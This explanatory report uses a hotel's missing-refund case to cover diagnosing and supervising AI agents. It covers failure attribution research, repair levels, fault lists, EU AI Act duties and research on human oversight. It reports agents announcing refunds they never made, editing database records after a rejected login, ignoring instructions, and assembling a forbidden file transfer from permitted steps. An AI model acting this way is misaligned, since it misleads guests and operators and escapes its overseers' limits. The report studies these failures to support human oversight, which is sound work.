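| EMFA, using GPT-4o | 69% | 45% |
| BLADE | 64% | 47% |
| DeFA, with its best model | 72% | 53% |

When researchers only showed models the trace, newer models were hardly better than GPT-4o at identifying the step that caused the failure. Most of the progress came from making a model reconstruct how information moved through the run. DeFA first works out which steps used the results of earlier ones. It then marks steps that may have broken a requirement, traces their effects forward and their sources backward, and looks for the correction that would have made the run succeed. In one case, an agent retrieved a correct table of the top ten films. A second agent left out the tenth film when comparing the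 table with another list, and three steps later the system gave the wrong count. DeFA identified the comparison as the source of the failure, because the table was correct and the final answer only repeated the error.

DeFA's advantage nearly disappears if an answer close to the right step is good enough. DeFA came within three steps in 69% to 72% of runs, compared with 61% to 73% for the same models shown the whole trace. An engineer who will read the surrounding steps anyway may not need DeFA's elaborate method.

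Scores also depend heavily on the test. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures, each made by replaying a successful run and inserting an error. On 300 of these, DeFA correctly named the agent at fault in up to 85.4% of the cases where that applied and the step in up to 80.3%, but it identified the kind of error at most 41% of the time. The agent and step scores are probably this high because an inserted error stands out more than one the agent reached by its own reasoning. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* reports that on one set of customer-service failures, always naming the last step was right 96% of the time, so a high score on that set is not evidence of diagnostic skill.

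Better records help considerably. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, gave a diagnosing model complete traces of 220 failures and then removed the inputs and system descriptions, leaving only what the agents had written. The model's accuracy at identifying the step responsible for the failure fell from 30% to 17%. They also judged that developers could not reliably diagnose at least 21% of the cases in the Who&When collection from the outputs it provides. A vendor that doesn't record tool inputs and results will have the same difficulty with the hotel's cases.

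If a hotel has only one agent, naming the responsible agent doesn't help the clerk, and giving the exact step number helps little. The clerk needs to know whether to suspect the login, the booking or the instructions. None of these benchmarks directly measures whether a diagnosis identifies which one to suspect.

### Testing a diagnosis by acting on it

Most of this research counts a diagnosis as right if it matches a human reader's. A better test is to fix the suspected cause and see whether the fault goes away, as a mechanic does by replacing a part. Shen and colleagues did something similar for agents. They restarted failed programming runs from many points, an average of 331 times per run, and measured how the agent's chance of success changed from step to step. Then they asked four models to mark the first mistake.

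The agent's chance of success had not dropped at 66% of the steps the models marked. Only 7 of 162 marks fell on the step where it dropped most. A human reader did not do much better, as five of the ten human marks the researchers tested were at steps with no drop. Two of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs, while the human reported a mistake in only one. So a clerk should ask a model "What did the agent do wrong?" only after the ledger shows that something went wrong.

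Canale and Soulis got more encouraging results by requiring models to propose a fix as well as locate the failure. Their agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, issuing refunds, cancelling orders and writing to customers. Thirteen models each read 62 failed runs and, for each run, named a step and proposed one replacement action. The researchers restored the shop to its state just before that step, substituted the proposed action and let the original agent continue. They then repeated the process with the agent's original action and scored each model on the difference in outcomes.

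Grok 4.7 raised the success rate the most, by 51.3 percentage points, and the smallest gain was 32.3 points, but the differences were too uncertain to rank the models. Every model failed to repair the same 5 of the 62 runs. These results don't contradict those of Shen and colleagues, who restarted the agent where it went wrong, so it could repeat its mistake. Canale and Soulis's models also supplied the missing action.

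A wrong diagnosis can make an agent more likely to fail. In one run, an agent issued a series of refunds correctly but failed to send the customer a complete email. Nine of the thirteen models proposed a new email, and with each of these the agent succeeded in at least four of five continuations. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a correct refund of €2.66 to €12.26. None of the five continuations succeeded after that change, compared with three of five when the researchers kept the agent's original action.

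The comparison with an unchanged run matters too. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs at a random step without correcting anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. So if someone at the hotel edits the agent's instructions and the next run succeeds, the edit may not be the reason.

### What product guides advise

Companies that sell agent software publish advice for tracing symptoms to causes. Redpanda's *Monitor Agent Activity* starts from patterns on a timeline of recent runs. Diagrid's *Operate AI agents*, written for "platform engineers and business operators", goes through the agent's parts in order.

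| Symptom | Suspect or first check | Guide |
|---|---|---|
| Every recent run fails | The agent's status, its connection to its tools, its instructions | Redpanda |
| Success and failure alternate | A tool or outside service that fails intermittently | Redpanda |
| Replies get slower during a session | A conversation history that is filling the model's input; clear it | Redpanda |
| Many model calls for a simple request | A loop | Redpanda |
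| No record of recent runs | A stopped agent or a failed installation | Redpanda |
| The agent is stuck | Whether the model answers when called directly | Diagrid |
| The answer is wrong | The input compared with the output | Diagrid |
| The agent can't reach a service | Whether its permissions still allow the call | Diagrid |

Diagrid's "Call model only" button sends a request to the model without using the agent's tools. If the model answers, the operator can rule out a model outage. Diagrid's guide also recommends checking the list of available tools before reading any runs, which takes seconds and could reveal that a tool, such as the one for payments, is missing.

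Redpanda's patterns are easier to recognise but less certain to indicate the right cause. An agent can alternate between success and failure even when the tool works, for instance if it sends a badly formed request on some runs. Neither guide reports how often its advice leads to the right cause.

Both guides are also mainly for failures that the software has already detected. In Diagrid's procedure for a misbehaving agent, the reader filters the list to failed or stalled runs, and in Redpanda's, the reader selects a red bar on the timeline. A clerk who followed either guide would probably miss a run in which the agent announced a refund it never requested. Diagrid's suggestion to reproduce a reported failure with the "Trigger agent" button would also be a poor choice here, because on a live system this might issue a real refund.

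### The missing refund as a decision tree

Suppose a guest says her refund never came, but the agent reports that it was issued. The tree below starts with the checks the clerk can make alone. Checks 1 to 4 change nothing, so a mistake in them only wastes time.

| Check | Who can make it | Answer | What this rules out | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Look for the refund in the payment company's ledger** | Clerk | Paid, with the right amount and card | The agent, its tool and its login | Give the guest the reference number for her bank |
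| | | Pending | Nothing yet | Look again the next day |
| | | Rejected by the bank | A failure to request the refund | Suspect the data: ask for current card details |
| | | Paid, but the wrong amount or guest | The login and the payment service | Go to 4 |
| | | No entry | The guest's bank | Go to 2 |
| **2. Look for the refund request in the trace** | Clerk, if the vendor's screen lists tool calls; otherwise the vendor | Request, followed by an error | A failure to make the request | Go to 3 |
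| | | Request accepted, with a reference number | An error message that the agent ignored | Ask the payment company about the number; it may belong to a test account |
| | | No request in a complete trace | The payment service and the login | Go to 4 |
| | | Trace missing or incomplete | Nothing | Ask the vendor |
| **3. See which other refunds went through around that time** | Clerk | The agent's other refunds did | The login and a general outage | Suspect this booking's data: go to 4 |
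| | | Only refunds from the card terminal did | A general outage at the payment company | Suspect the agent's login or payment tool |
| | | None | Nothing, if nobody else tried | Ask the payment company whether it had an outage |
| **4. Read the booking, the guest's messages and the agent's instructions** | Clerk; the owner for the instructions | The rate, amount or card is wrong | No need to suspect the model yet | Correct the data |
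| | | The refund had to go through someone else | The payment tool | Suspect the task or the instructions about handing it over |
| | | Everything is in order | The data and the task | Go to 5 |
| **5. Repeat the case many times on a test copy, changing one part at a time** | Vendor | It works once the memory is clear | The model version, probably | Suspect the stored memory |
| | | It works with the previous model | The instructions on their own | Suspect the new model version |
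| | | It fails now and then whatever changes | A single faulty part | Treat it as a failure rate |

Suppose the ledger has no entry for this guest, which rules out her bank as the cause. The vendor's screen lists a refund request at 3:05 a.m., followed by "unauthorized". The card terminal refunded another guest at 3:20, so the payment company was working. That leaves the agent's login or its payment tool, and the error message makes the login much more likely. The clerk has found the likely cause in three checks without opening the instructions or learning anything about the model.

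The expired login explains the missing money but not the false message. An agent that receives "unauthorized" should tell the guest that the refund failed, so there is a second fault, either in how the harness reports errors or in how the model handles them. If the owner only renews the login, the agent will make the same false promise the next time a tool fails. The clerk can't diagnose this second fault but can report it separately.

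If the trace contains no request, the clerk should check whether the agent handed the task to a person, which should have left a request in someone's inbox. *ProbeAgent* (2026) collected 1,244 agent failures in 347 test environments and sorted them into types, including planning an action without carrying it out and treating a transfer to a human as completion of the task. Either failure could leave the guest with a confident message and nothing in the ledger.

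### Where the comparison with equipment fails

An intermittent fault in a machine has a physical cause, which a workshop can often expose by heating, chilling or shaking the machine. An agent, however, can fail occasionally even when every part is as its makers intended, because the model's output varies between runs. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) warns that developers may be unable to tell whether a failure came from a real defect, this random variation, the agent's surroundings or some mixture of them. If the cause is random variation, the hotel has no part to replace and must decide whether the share of refunds its agent gets wrong is acceptable.

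The swap test also assumes that the rest of the system stays the same. A vendor can switch the hotel's agent to a new model overnight, and the company that supplies the model may change it without the vendor's knowledge. Cars that receive software updates by radio have a mild version of this problem, but they normally display which version they are running. Diagrid's screen shows when someone last updated the agent's configuration, which would reveal the vendor's change but perhaps not the supplier's. A vendor could watch for both by running the same few dozen test cases every week and comparing the failure rates. Otherwise, a clerk who notices that the agent began misquoting the cancellation policy on Tuesday may spend a long time looking for an edit when the cause was a change to the model.

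Instructions are harder to isolate than an ignition coil, which does one job in one cylinder, so a mechanic who replaces it only has to check that the engine runs smoothly. The instruction "Always leave the guest reassured" might be there to improve the agent's tone, but also lead it to announce refunds too early. Deleting it could fix the refund problem but make the agent's replies to complaints worse. The vendor therefore has to retest much more than refunds after changing a few words.

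Finally, a language model's wrong diagnosis can mislead more easily than a wrong fault code because it comes with a well-written argument. In *Fine-MFA*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026) had five models explain 270 failures by agents that operated computers or simulated robots. The best combination of model and harness scored 75.7 out of 100 for supporting its diagnosis with evidence from the record, but only 39.3 for locating the original error and 35.6 for classifying it. Its accounts of how the error had spread scored 84.9 for consistency with the record, but only 15.0 for identifying the steps involved. Someone who checked its quotations would have found most of them sound and could easily have accepted the wrong cause.

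Those models were explaining other agents' failures, and the hotel's agent has no obvious advantage when it explains its own. If the clerk asks about the missing refund, the agent might answer that bank transfers usually take three to five working days. That is generally true and would satisfy the guest. The clerk can test whether it explains this case by asking what the ledger would contain if the bank were causing the delay. The refund would appear as sent, so if there is no entry, the bank is not holding her money.

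## Repair, shutdown and calling for help

Once the clerk traces a missing refund to an expired login, somebody has to renew the login, pay the guest and decide whether the agent can keep working in the meantime. The clerk might be allowed to do only one of these. Armed forces have the same problem with trucks and generators, so they divide repairs into levels according to who does the work.

### Levels of maintenance

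An older US Army manual, *TM 55-4920-227-15*, assigns the lowest level of maintenance to the equipment's user. This level covers "servicing, cleaning, lubricating, and limited adjustments", and replacing the items this work requires. Trained staff do the next level, and depots do the highest. AcqNotes' *Depot Level Maintenance*, a reference page on US defence purchasing, says depots overhaul and rebuild equipment, with larger workshops and more skilled people.

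Military services divide maintenance into levels differently. The U.S. Army's *Army Materiel Maintenance Policy* (2023) groups operators' work and local workshops' repairs as "field" maintenance and heavier work as "sustainment", while the Department of the Air Force's *DAFPD21-1* (2024) keeps three levels.

AcqNotes also assigns all software maintenance to the depot. An agent's instructions, harness and model are all software, so by this definition its maker must handle almost any change to the agent itself. The operator can still deal with things around the agent, such as the bookings it reads and the switch that stops it.

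An operator-level repair for an agent is one that the operator can carry out from written steps and confirm in the system of record. It must also leave the agent's instructions, harness and model unchanged. Correcting a wrong card number qualifies, but rewording an instruction doesn't, because the operator has no way to confirm that the change hasn't harmed the agent's other work.

| Level | At the hotel | Typical work |
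|---|---|---|
| Operator | Night clerk | Pause the agent, correct a booking, refund a guest at the card terminal |
| Field | Owner, or the vendor's support staff | Renew a login, change the refund limit, switch back to the previous version |
| Maker | Vendor's engineers | Change and retest the instructions, harness or model |

### How far basic skills go

The best evidence on how many repairs need a specialist comes from hospitals in poor countries. Malkin and Garst's *An Evidence-Based Curriculum for Biomedical Technician’s Assistants in Resource-Poor Settings* describes a study in which about 100 engineering students, technicians and engineers visited 60 such hospitals between 2003 and 2008. The volunteers filed 2,849 reports on broken equipment, 2,529 of them on medical or laboratory devices. They had a basic toolkit, up to $50 for local parts and expert advice over the internet.

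They returned 1,821 devices (72%) to service without importing any parts. Passing a bench test was not enough for a device to count as repaired; the hospital's staff had to be using it again. A vendor could apply the same rule to AI agents by keeping a support ticket open until the operator is using the agent again, rather than closing it because the agent worked once.

For 1,704 of these repairs, the reports were detailed enough to show what the volunteer had needed to know:

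| Kind of knowledge | Share of repairs |
|---|---|
| Installation, or training the user | 25% |
| Plumbing | 19% |
| Electrical | 18% |
| Mechanical | 18% |
| Power supply, such as plugs, batteries and fuses | 14% |
| Motors | 5% |

The researchers then counted how many of the repairs a person could have done if they could read, write and handle fractions but had never studied the machines. They found that 66% required only skills from a list of 107, such as replacing a fuse or cleaning a lens. Each skill takes no more than about two hours to teach.

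Malkin and Garst are too optimistic in concluding that an assistant with this training could return 66% of a hospital's broken equipment to service. The 66% is a share of the successful repairs, and only 72% of repairs succeeded, so the share of all broken devices is about 48%. The volunteers also knew more engineering than the assistants would, and the study left out devices that were idle only for lack of supplies such as electrodes. Even so, an assistant with five weeks of classes might be able to fix nearly half the breakdowns in a hospital that has no engineer.

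In the largest group of repairs, the device mostly worked and the staff didn't know how to use it. Similarly, a clerk at the hotel may report that the agent "refuses to give refunds" when it is following a €100 limit that nobody told the night staff about. An expired login, like a blown fuse, stops everything and takes minutes to replace.

No comparable count seems to exist for agents, but any vendor could make one from its support tickets by recording which action ended each problem and whether a clerk with written steps could have taken it. The most common actions that a clerk could take would make up a short training course.

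The comparison fails in one respect. A broken infusion pump usually sits in a cupboard until somebody repairs it, but an agent may issue five wrong refunds before anyone notices, and repairing the agent doesn't recover the money.

### Checks before, during and after a shift

The U.S. Army's *Preventive Maintenance Checks & Services* calls for soldiers who operate equipment to check it before, during and after operation, compare its performance with a written standard, and report problems early. According to the Army's *Hip-Pocket Guide Field Maintenance Work Flow*, the operator either finds no fault, fixes a fault on the spot and records it, or records a fault beyond the operator's level and passes it to the maintenance supervisor.

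The manuals lay the checks out in a table. In *TM 55-8145-202-14*, the columns list the time of the check, the item, the procedure, and the conditions that make the equipment "Not Fully Mission Capable". The last column is the most useful to copy because it defines in advance what counts as too broken to use, so a tired clerk doesn't have to argue about it.

| When | Check | Take the agent off payments if |
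|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | The vendor's screen lists the booking and payment tools as connected; the evening staff have passed on any open problems | The payment tool is missing |
| At 2 and 5 a.m. | Each new refund appears once in the payment ledger, with the right amount and guest | A booking has two refunds, or money went to the wrong guest |
| After the shift | The ledger and the agent's screen list the same refunds | The lists differ and nobody can explain why |

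The army's manuals let the operator of equipment that has to run continuously check whatever is accessible without disturbing it and leave the rest for the next shutdown. The hotel's agent has no scheduled shutdowns, so the vendor would have to arrange one for any checks the clerk can't do while guests are writing to it.

A printed card is probably the right format. *User Care of Medical Equipment* (Gammie, 2014), a guide published with a Fijian medical college, provides checklists for hospital staff to keep beside each device. The hotel's card would list different things from a soldier's or a nurse's, because agents don't wear out. The clerk would check for changes since yesterday, such as a lapsed login, a new version or an edited price list.

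### When the specialist is out of reach

Space agencies have studied what happens when a crew has a fault and can't talk with experts in real time. On the International Space Station, controllers on the ground monitor the systems and do much of the diagnosis. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a crew there could wait about 45 minutes for an answer to one question.

In work published in 2013, Jeremy Frank and colleagues at NASA simulated this in a mock-up of a deep-space habitat. Crews and flight controllers worked through routine tasks, equipment failures and medical emergencies with delays of about a second to five minutes. In some sessions, they followed the space station's normal practice. In others, the crew had software that displayed procedures step by step, better tools for interpreting alarms, and text messaging with the ground.

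Workload generally rose with the delay for both groups, and the added tools reduced it. When the delay grew from 50 seconds to five minutes, crews rated their workload higher under normal practice but not with the tools. NASA later tried the idea in orbit, where astronauts took over two systems that ground controllers had been managing, a water-quality analyser and the station's non-critical laptops. Software interpreted the readings and recommended the next step.

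Astronauts are among the most thoroughly trained operators, and their five-minute delay is short compared with the hotel's wait until its vendor opens. The workload ratings also don't establish that the crews made better repairs. The choice of tools still carries over, though. The crews did better with written procedures, alarms that came with an interpretation, and messages in text, and a vendor could supply all three to a clerk. NASA chose non-critical systems for its trial in orbit, and a hotel should likewise give the clerk authority over room changes before refunds.

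### Seven ways to intervene

A clerk or an owner can do roughly seven things when an agent misbehaves, listed in the table starting with the easiest to reverse. Products vary, so the hotel should confirm each row with its vendor.

| Action | What it can cure | What it may destroy | Can the hotel reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Nothing, but it limits further harm | Little, if the product saves the unfinished run | Yes |
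| Cut to read-only | Nothing, but it prevents changes to bookings and money | Little | Yes |
| Return to an earlier version | A fault that arrived with an update | The faulty set-up, unless the vendor keeps a copy | Usually, while both versions exist |
| Revoke a login | Misuse of that login | Little evidence, but other software may need the same login | Only by creating a new login |
| Restart | A frozen program or a dropped connection | Unsent trace records and the state of unfinished work | No |
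| Clear memory | A misleading note or an overlong conversation | The text that misled the agent | Only from a copy |
| Undo an action | Some wrong changes to records | The record of the original mistake, if the system overwrites it | Often there is no true undo |

The clerk should pause the agent and copy the conversation and the list of tool calls before restarting it or clearing its memory. Pausing and copying don't fix the problem, but they are the safest actions to take before anybody knows the cause. Restarting and clearing the memory are the most likely to leave the vendor's engineer with a working agent and no explanation of what went wrong. They are also the most tempting, because they so often work on a phone or a laptop.

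**Pausing.** A pause button may stop only the agent's next step. If the harness sent a refund request a second earlier, the payment company will still process it, so the clerk has to check the ledger after pausing. Guests will also keep writing, and they will think the hotel is ignoring them unless the vendor has set up an automatic reply with the front desk's number.

The harness or the payment company has to enforce **read-only access**. If the agent is only instructed "do not issue refunds tonight", it can still issue them, and ignored instructions were among the most common complaints that Mittal and colleagues collected. Even with read-only access, the agent can promise a guest a refund it can no longer issue. To prevent this, the vendor needs to hold messages about money until a person has seen them.

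Revoking the agent's payment login works even if the vendor's system has stopped responding, because the payment company enforces it. But in the refund scenario from Mittal and colleagues' survey, a rejected access key led the agent to start editing refund records in the business's database. The clerk should therefore pause the agent before anyone revokes the login.

**Restarting and retrying.** Huo and colleagues advise organisations to try to recover an agent before rolling it back or escalating the problem. They suggest asking the agent to reflect on its error and try again, rerunning the task from the point where it went wrong, or giving the agent a correction. They also advise recording the result of each attempt. They consider this quicker and less risky than redeploying the agent.

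Retrying is good advice for a badly worded reply, but retrying a refund that timed out may pay the guest twice. Engineers can remove most of this danger with an idempotency key, a unique label that a program attaches to a payment request. If the same label arrives twice, the payment company acts on it only once. The harness must reuse the same label after a restart, or the payment company will treat the repeat as a new refund.

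**Returning to an earlier version** helps only if the fault came with the update. It won't correct a wrong rate in the booking system, and the older version may still read any misleading notes that the newer one stored. The supplier may also have withdrawn the older model. In their checklist, Huo and colleagues tell organisations to establish rollback procedures, but their practical advice under that heading is about which of the agent's decisions a person should review.

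### What nobody can undo

For most of what the hotel's agent does, the best available remedy is a second action that offsets the first. Database engineers have called this a compensating transaction since the 1980s. The software term "rolling back" is misleading for these actions because it suggests that the world returns to its earlier state.

How well a repair works depends on who else has acted in the meantime. The clerk can restore a guest's arrival time exactly, and can recover a cancelled room until a travel website sells it. The payment company may agree to cancel a refund that is still pending, but once the money has gone, the hotel can only ask the guest to pay again. The hotel can apologise for a message that a guest has already read, but if the message contained another guest's home address, no one can undo the disclosure.

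It is often easier to delay an action than to reverse it. The harness could hold every refund over €50 until 7 a.m. A card refund usually takes days to reach the guest, so the delay makes little difference to her, and the clerk can cancel the refund overnight by deleting a line from a queue. The agent's message would have to change to "we will issue your refund in the morning", which also avoids claiming that the refund has already been issued.

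### When a faulty agent may stay in use

Shutting the agent down has drawbacks too, because a single clerk may then have to answer every guest by hand, and some guests will wait until morning. Airlines have a well-developed way to decide when a faulty machine is still good enough to use.

An airliner can legally take off with certain equipment broken, as specified in its minimum equipment list. The manufacturer and the aviation authority agree on a master list for each type of aircraft. Each airline then writes its own, which may be stricter than the master list but not looser. Each entry gives the number of units installed, the number that must work, any conditions or special procedures, and a repair deadline. For example, the weather radar may be out of order if the forecast shows no storms along the route.

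In the United States, most repair deadlines fall into standard categories of 3, 10 or 120 days, not counting the day someone discovers the fault. Crews or mechanics put a label beside the broken item so that nobody relies on it. Any item that matters to safe flight but isn't on the list has to work. The captain can refuse to fly even when the list allows it.

Three rules of this kind for the hotel's agent might read as follows.

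| Fault | The agent may stay in use if | Limits while the fault lasts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment login has expired | A test request shows that the agent reports the failure correctly | The agent answers questions and changes bookings; the clerk issues refunds at the card terminal; a note on the desk tells every shift | 3 days |
| The trace no longer records what the agent's tools did | The booking system and the ledger still keep their own records | Read-only access; the clerk makes all changes by hand | Noon the next day |
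| The agent told one guest about a refund that doesn't exist, and nobody knows why | The clerk has checked all of the night's other refunds against the ledger | The harness holds messages about money until the clerk has seen the ledger entry | 10 days; pause the agent at the second case |

Any problem not on the list requires pausing the agent, including a payment to the wrong person, two payments on one booking, or any disclosure of a guest's details. As in the airlines' practice, the clerk could be stricter than the list but never more lenient, so an owner who wants the agent running on a busy Saturday would have to change the written rule and sign it. The deadlines matter because a workaround that doesn't inconvenience the owner can easily last all year. For example, if a login expired in March, the night clerk could still be entering refunds by hand in November.

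The hotel's list would have much weaker support than an airline's. Aircraft makers know how many radios an aircraft needs because they have analysed what happens when one fails, and a broken radio doesn't affect the landing gear. The agent's false refund message, however, may be the first sign of a fault that also affects cancellations. Airlines also apply their list before take-off and use other procedures in the air, whereas the hotel's agent always has work in progress, so the clerk has to deal with any unfinished requests before applying a rule.

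### What to send the specialist

A report to somebody far away has to be complete the first time. If the clerk leaves out one detail, the vendor may ask for it at nine in the morning, two hours after the clerk has gone home. The clerk then answers the following night, which delays the repair by a day.

In the hospital study, a second person tried to work out from each volunteer's report what had gone wrong and what knowledge the repair had needed. For 117 of the 1,821 repaired devices, the report didn't contain enough information to do this, although the volunteers knew that others would rely on their reports.

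For the expired login, the clerk's email might read:

> At 3:06 a.m. the agent told the guest on booking 4502 that it had refunded €90. The payment ledger had no entry for the refund when I looked at 3:31. The agent's screen lists a refund request at 3:05 with the error "unauthorized". The card terminal refunded another guest at 3:20. The agent's last successful refund was at 11:48 p.m. Refund requests from two more guests have since failed with the same error. The screen shows that the agent is on version 8.2, updated yesterday at 4 p.m. I cut the agent to read-only at 3:33. I have not restarted it or cleared anything. I have attached the conversation and the list of tool calls. My guess is that the login has expired. Please tell me by 6 a.m., or tell the owner by 10, whether to pay the three guests by hand.

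The engineer can use the times of the last success and the first failure to find the relevant part of the logs. The clerk's own actions belong in the report because each of them may have altered the evidence, and the engineer may be most glad to read that the clerk has not restarted the agent. The clerk's guess comes last and is labelled as a guess, so that nobody mistakes it for an observation.

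The clerk should copy the exact error message, since "the refund didn't work" could describe many different faults. The clerk should also copy the agent's message to the guest, because the false promise is a separate fault from the login problem. If the fault comes and goes, the clerk should say how many similar requests succeeded that night, to help the engineer estimate how many attempts it will take to reproduce the failure.

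Huo and colleagues recommend that organisations match each user's report with the trace of the run and the state of its environment, then rank reports by frequency and by damage to the business. The vendor can use the booking number and time to find the right trace, and the number of affected guests to help decide which hotel to help first. The email does not need guests' names and should never include card numbers. The attached conversation may contain private details, so the clerk should send it through the channel the hotel and vendor have agreed on for guest data.

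The vendor could produce most of this automatically. A "report a problem" button beside each conversation could save the trace, the version, the recent errors and the settings before anyone touches the agent. The clerk would then add only what the software doesn't have, namely the ledger entry, the refund at the terminal and what the guest said at the desk.

### What EU law requires

Some organisations will soon have a legal duty to do much of this. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the AI Act's requirements for those who deploy high-risk systems. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as support. They must also monitor the system and keep the logs it generates for at least six months, if those logs are under their control.

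If a deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, the deployer must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. A system on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

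Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one of the standards for high-risk systems and were still working on the rest, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

These duties probably wouldn't apply to the hotel's agent even after 2027. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Bookings, refunds and messages to hotel guests aren't among them, and the agent isn't a safety component of a regulated product.

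The answer is only probable because it depends on what the system is for. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* tells readers to start from the purpose the provider specifies. An agent that judged callers' emotions from their voices would be on the high-risk list, as would one that sorted job applications or allocated shifts according to how staff behave. If the manager had the booking agent rank job applications, the hotel might take on the heavier duties of a provider, because it would have turned an ordinary system into a high-risk one.

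Two lighter obligations now apply to the hotel or its vendor. All deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, taking into account the staff's training and how they use the system. Under the amended text, nobody has to guarantee a particular level of knowledge, so an hour spent teaching the night clerk to read the ledger beside the agent's screen might well count. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a note from the law firm Steptoe, explains that the Act's transparency duties have generally applied since 2 August 2026. The main one for a guest-facing agent requires the vendor to make sure guests know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious.

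The high-risk rules are still a reasonable model for a hotel that wants to do this properly. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns smaller firms that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. It calls for a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in, a route for escalating the problem and a record of what happened. For the hotel, this could be one page containing the clerk's written permission to pause the agent, the three fault rules and the owner's phone number.

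Six months is also a sensible period for keeping the agent's traces. Cardholders often have about four months to dispute a payment, and a hotel that deletes its traces after 30 days may have nothing left to examine when a dispute arrives. But data protection law forbids keeping guests' personal details longer than necessary, so the hotel could keep the refund calls for six months and delete the guests' messages much sooner.

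## Whether an untrained person can supervise an agent

A hotel that relies on its night clerk to check refunds, answer alarms and pause the agent is assuming that an untrained person can supervise it. The case for this has four premises:

1. The clerk knows what outcome the guest and the hotel wanted.
2. Someone can put the evidence in a form the clerk can read.
3. The clerk will look at the evidence, and will still be looking after months without trouble.
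4. The clerk can act before the harm is done.

If all four conditions hold, the clerk doesn't need to understand language models, just as a shop manager can check a till without understanding its electronics. If any one fails, the clerk can't effectively supervise the agent, even if the hotel has assigned them that job. Most of the research on this question is about programmers, who differ from the clerk in important ways.

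### Knowing what was wanted

Clerks know their own work, and that seems to matter more than knowing about AI. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes delivered a program with a silent defect, one that broke a requirement but passed the visible checks. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of these defects, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%. Participants' experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The groups were small (seven advanced programmers and six beginners), but the result favours clerks, who are experienced at judging bookings.

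One objection is that people often don't know what they want until they see it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), employees of a large technology firm used an agent that operates a web browser, and their idea of a correct result often changed as the agent worked. This is a serious problem for a reply to an angry guest, which two good clerks might write quite differently, but less of a problem for refunds, because the booking terms fix the amount.

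Knowledge of the work can also fade. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an "irony of automation" that machines take over the routine work through which people keep the skill they need when the machine fails. If the agent issues every refund for two years, the next night clerk may never have issued one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that staff regularly do the underlying task without the AI. Hotel staff, for example, could issue refunds by hand one evening a week.

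### Evidence a clerk can read

A request can look harmless on its own and still complete something the user has forbidden. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The request seems fine because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary.

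The researchers asked 80 volunteers, recruited through social media, to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of which were forbidden. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
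| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the evidence. The benefit of rearranging it is uncertain, because the adjusted difference between the last two displays could be anywhere from 19.7 points fewer wrong approvals to 3.8 points more. Still, the change is easy to make at the hotel. Instead of asking "Refund €140 on booking 4471?", which encourages a yes, the request could say "This would bring refunds on booking 4471 to €280; the guest paid €140", which gives the operator a reason to check.

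A clearer display may make people more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an improved display on 12 people. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. Hossain and colleagues add that the reviewer also has to trust a summary of consequences, and they have not yet tested whether people notice when one is wrong.

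The clerk can avoid much of this by checking results instead of the agent's process. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' sessions, the log listed three items as added to an online shopping basket. The participant believed it, but the basket contained only two, which anyone could have seen by opening it. A refund is as easy to check in the payment ledger. For work that leaves no such record, such as advice to guests, the premise that an untrained person can supervise the agent is much weaker.

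### Whether anyone keeps looking

People are bad at checking reliable machines. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. People caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability kept changing. The problem largely disappeared when watching the gauges was their only job, but a night clerk supervising an agent has other work to do.

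This lapse in checking is called complacency. A related problem, automation bias, is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some students a computer aid that was usually right. Those students missed 41% of the events the aid failed to point out, while students who had the same gauges but no aid missed 3%.

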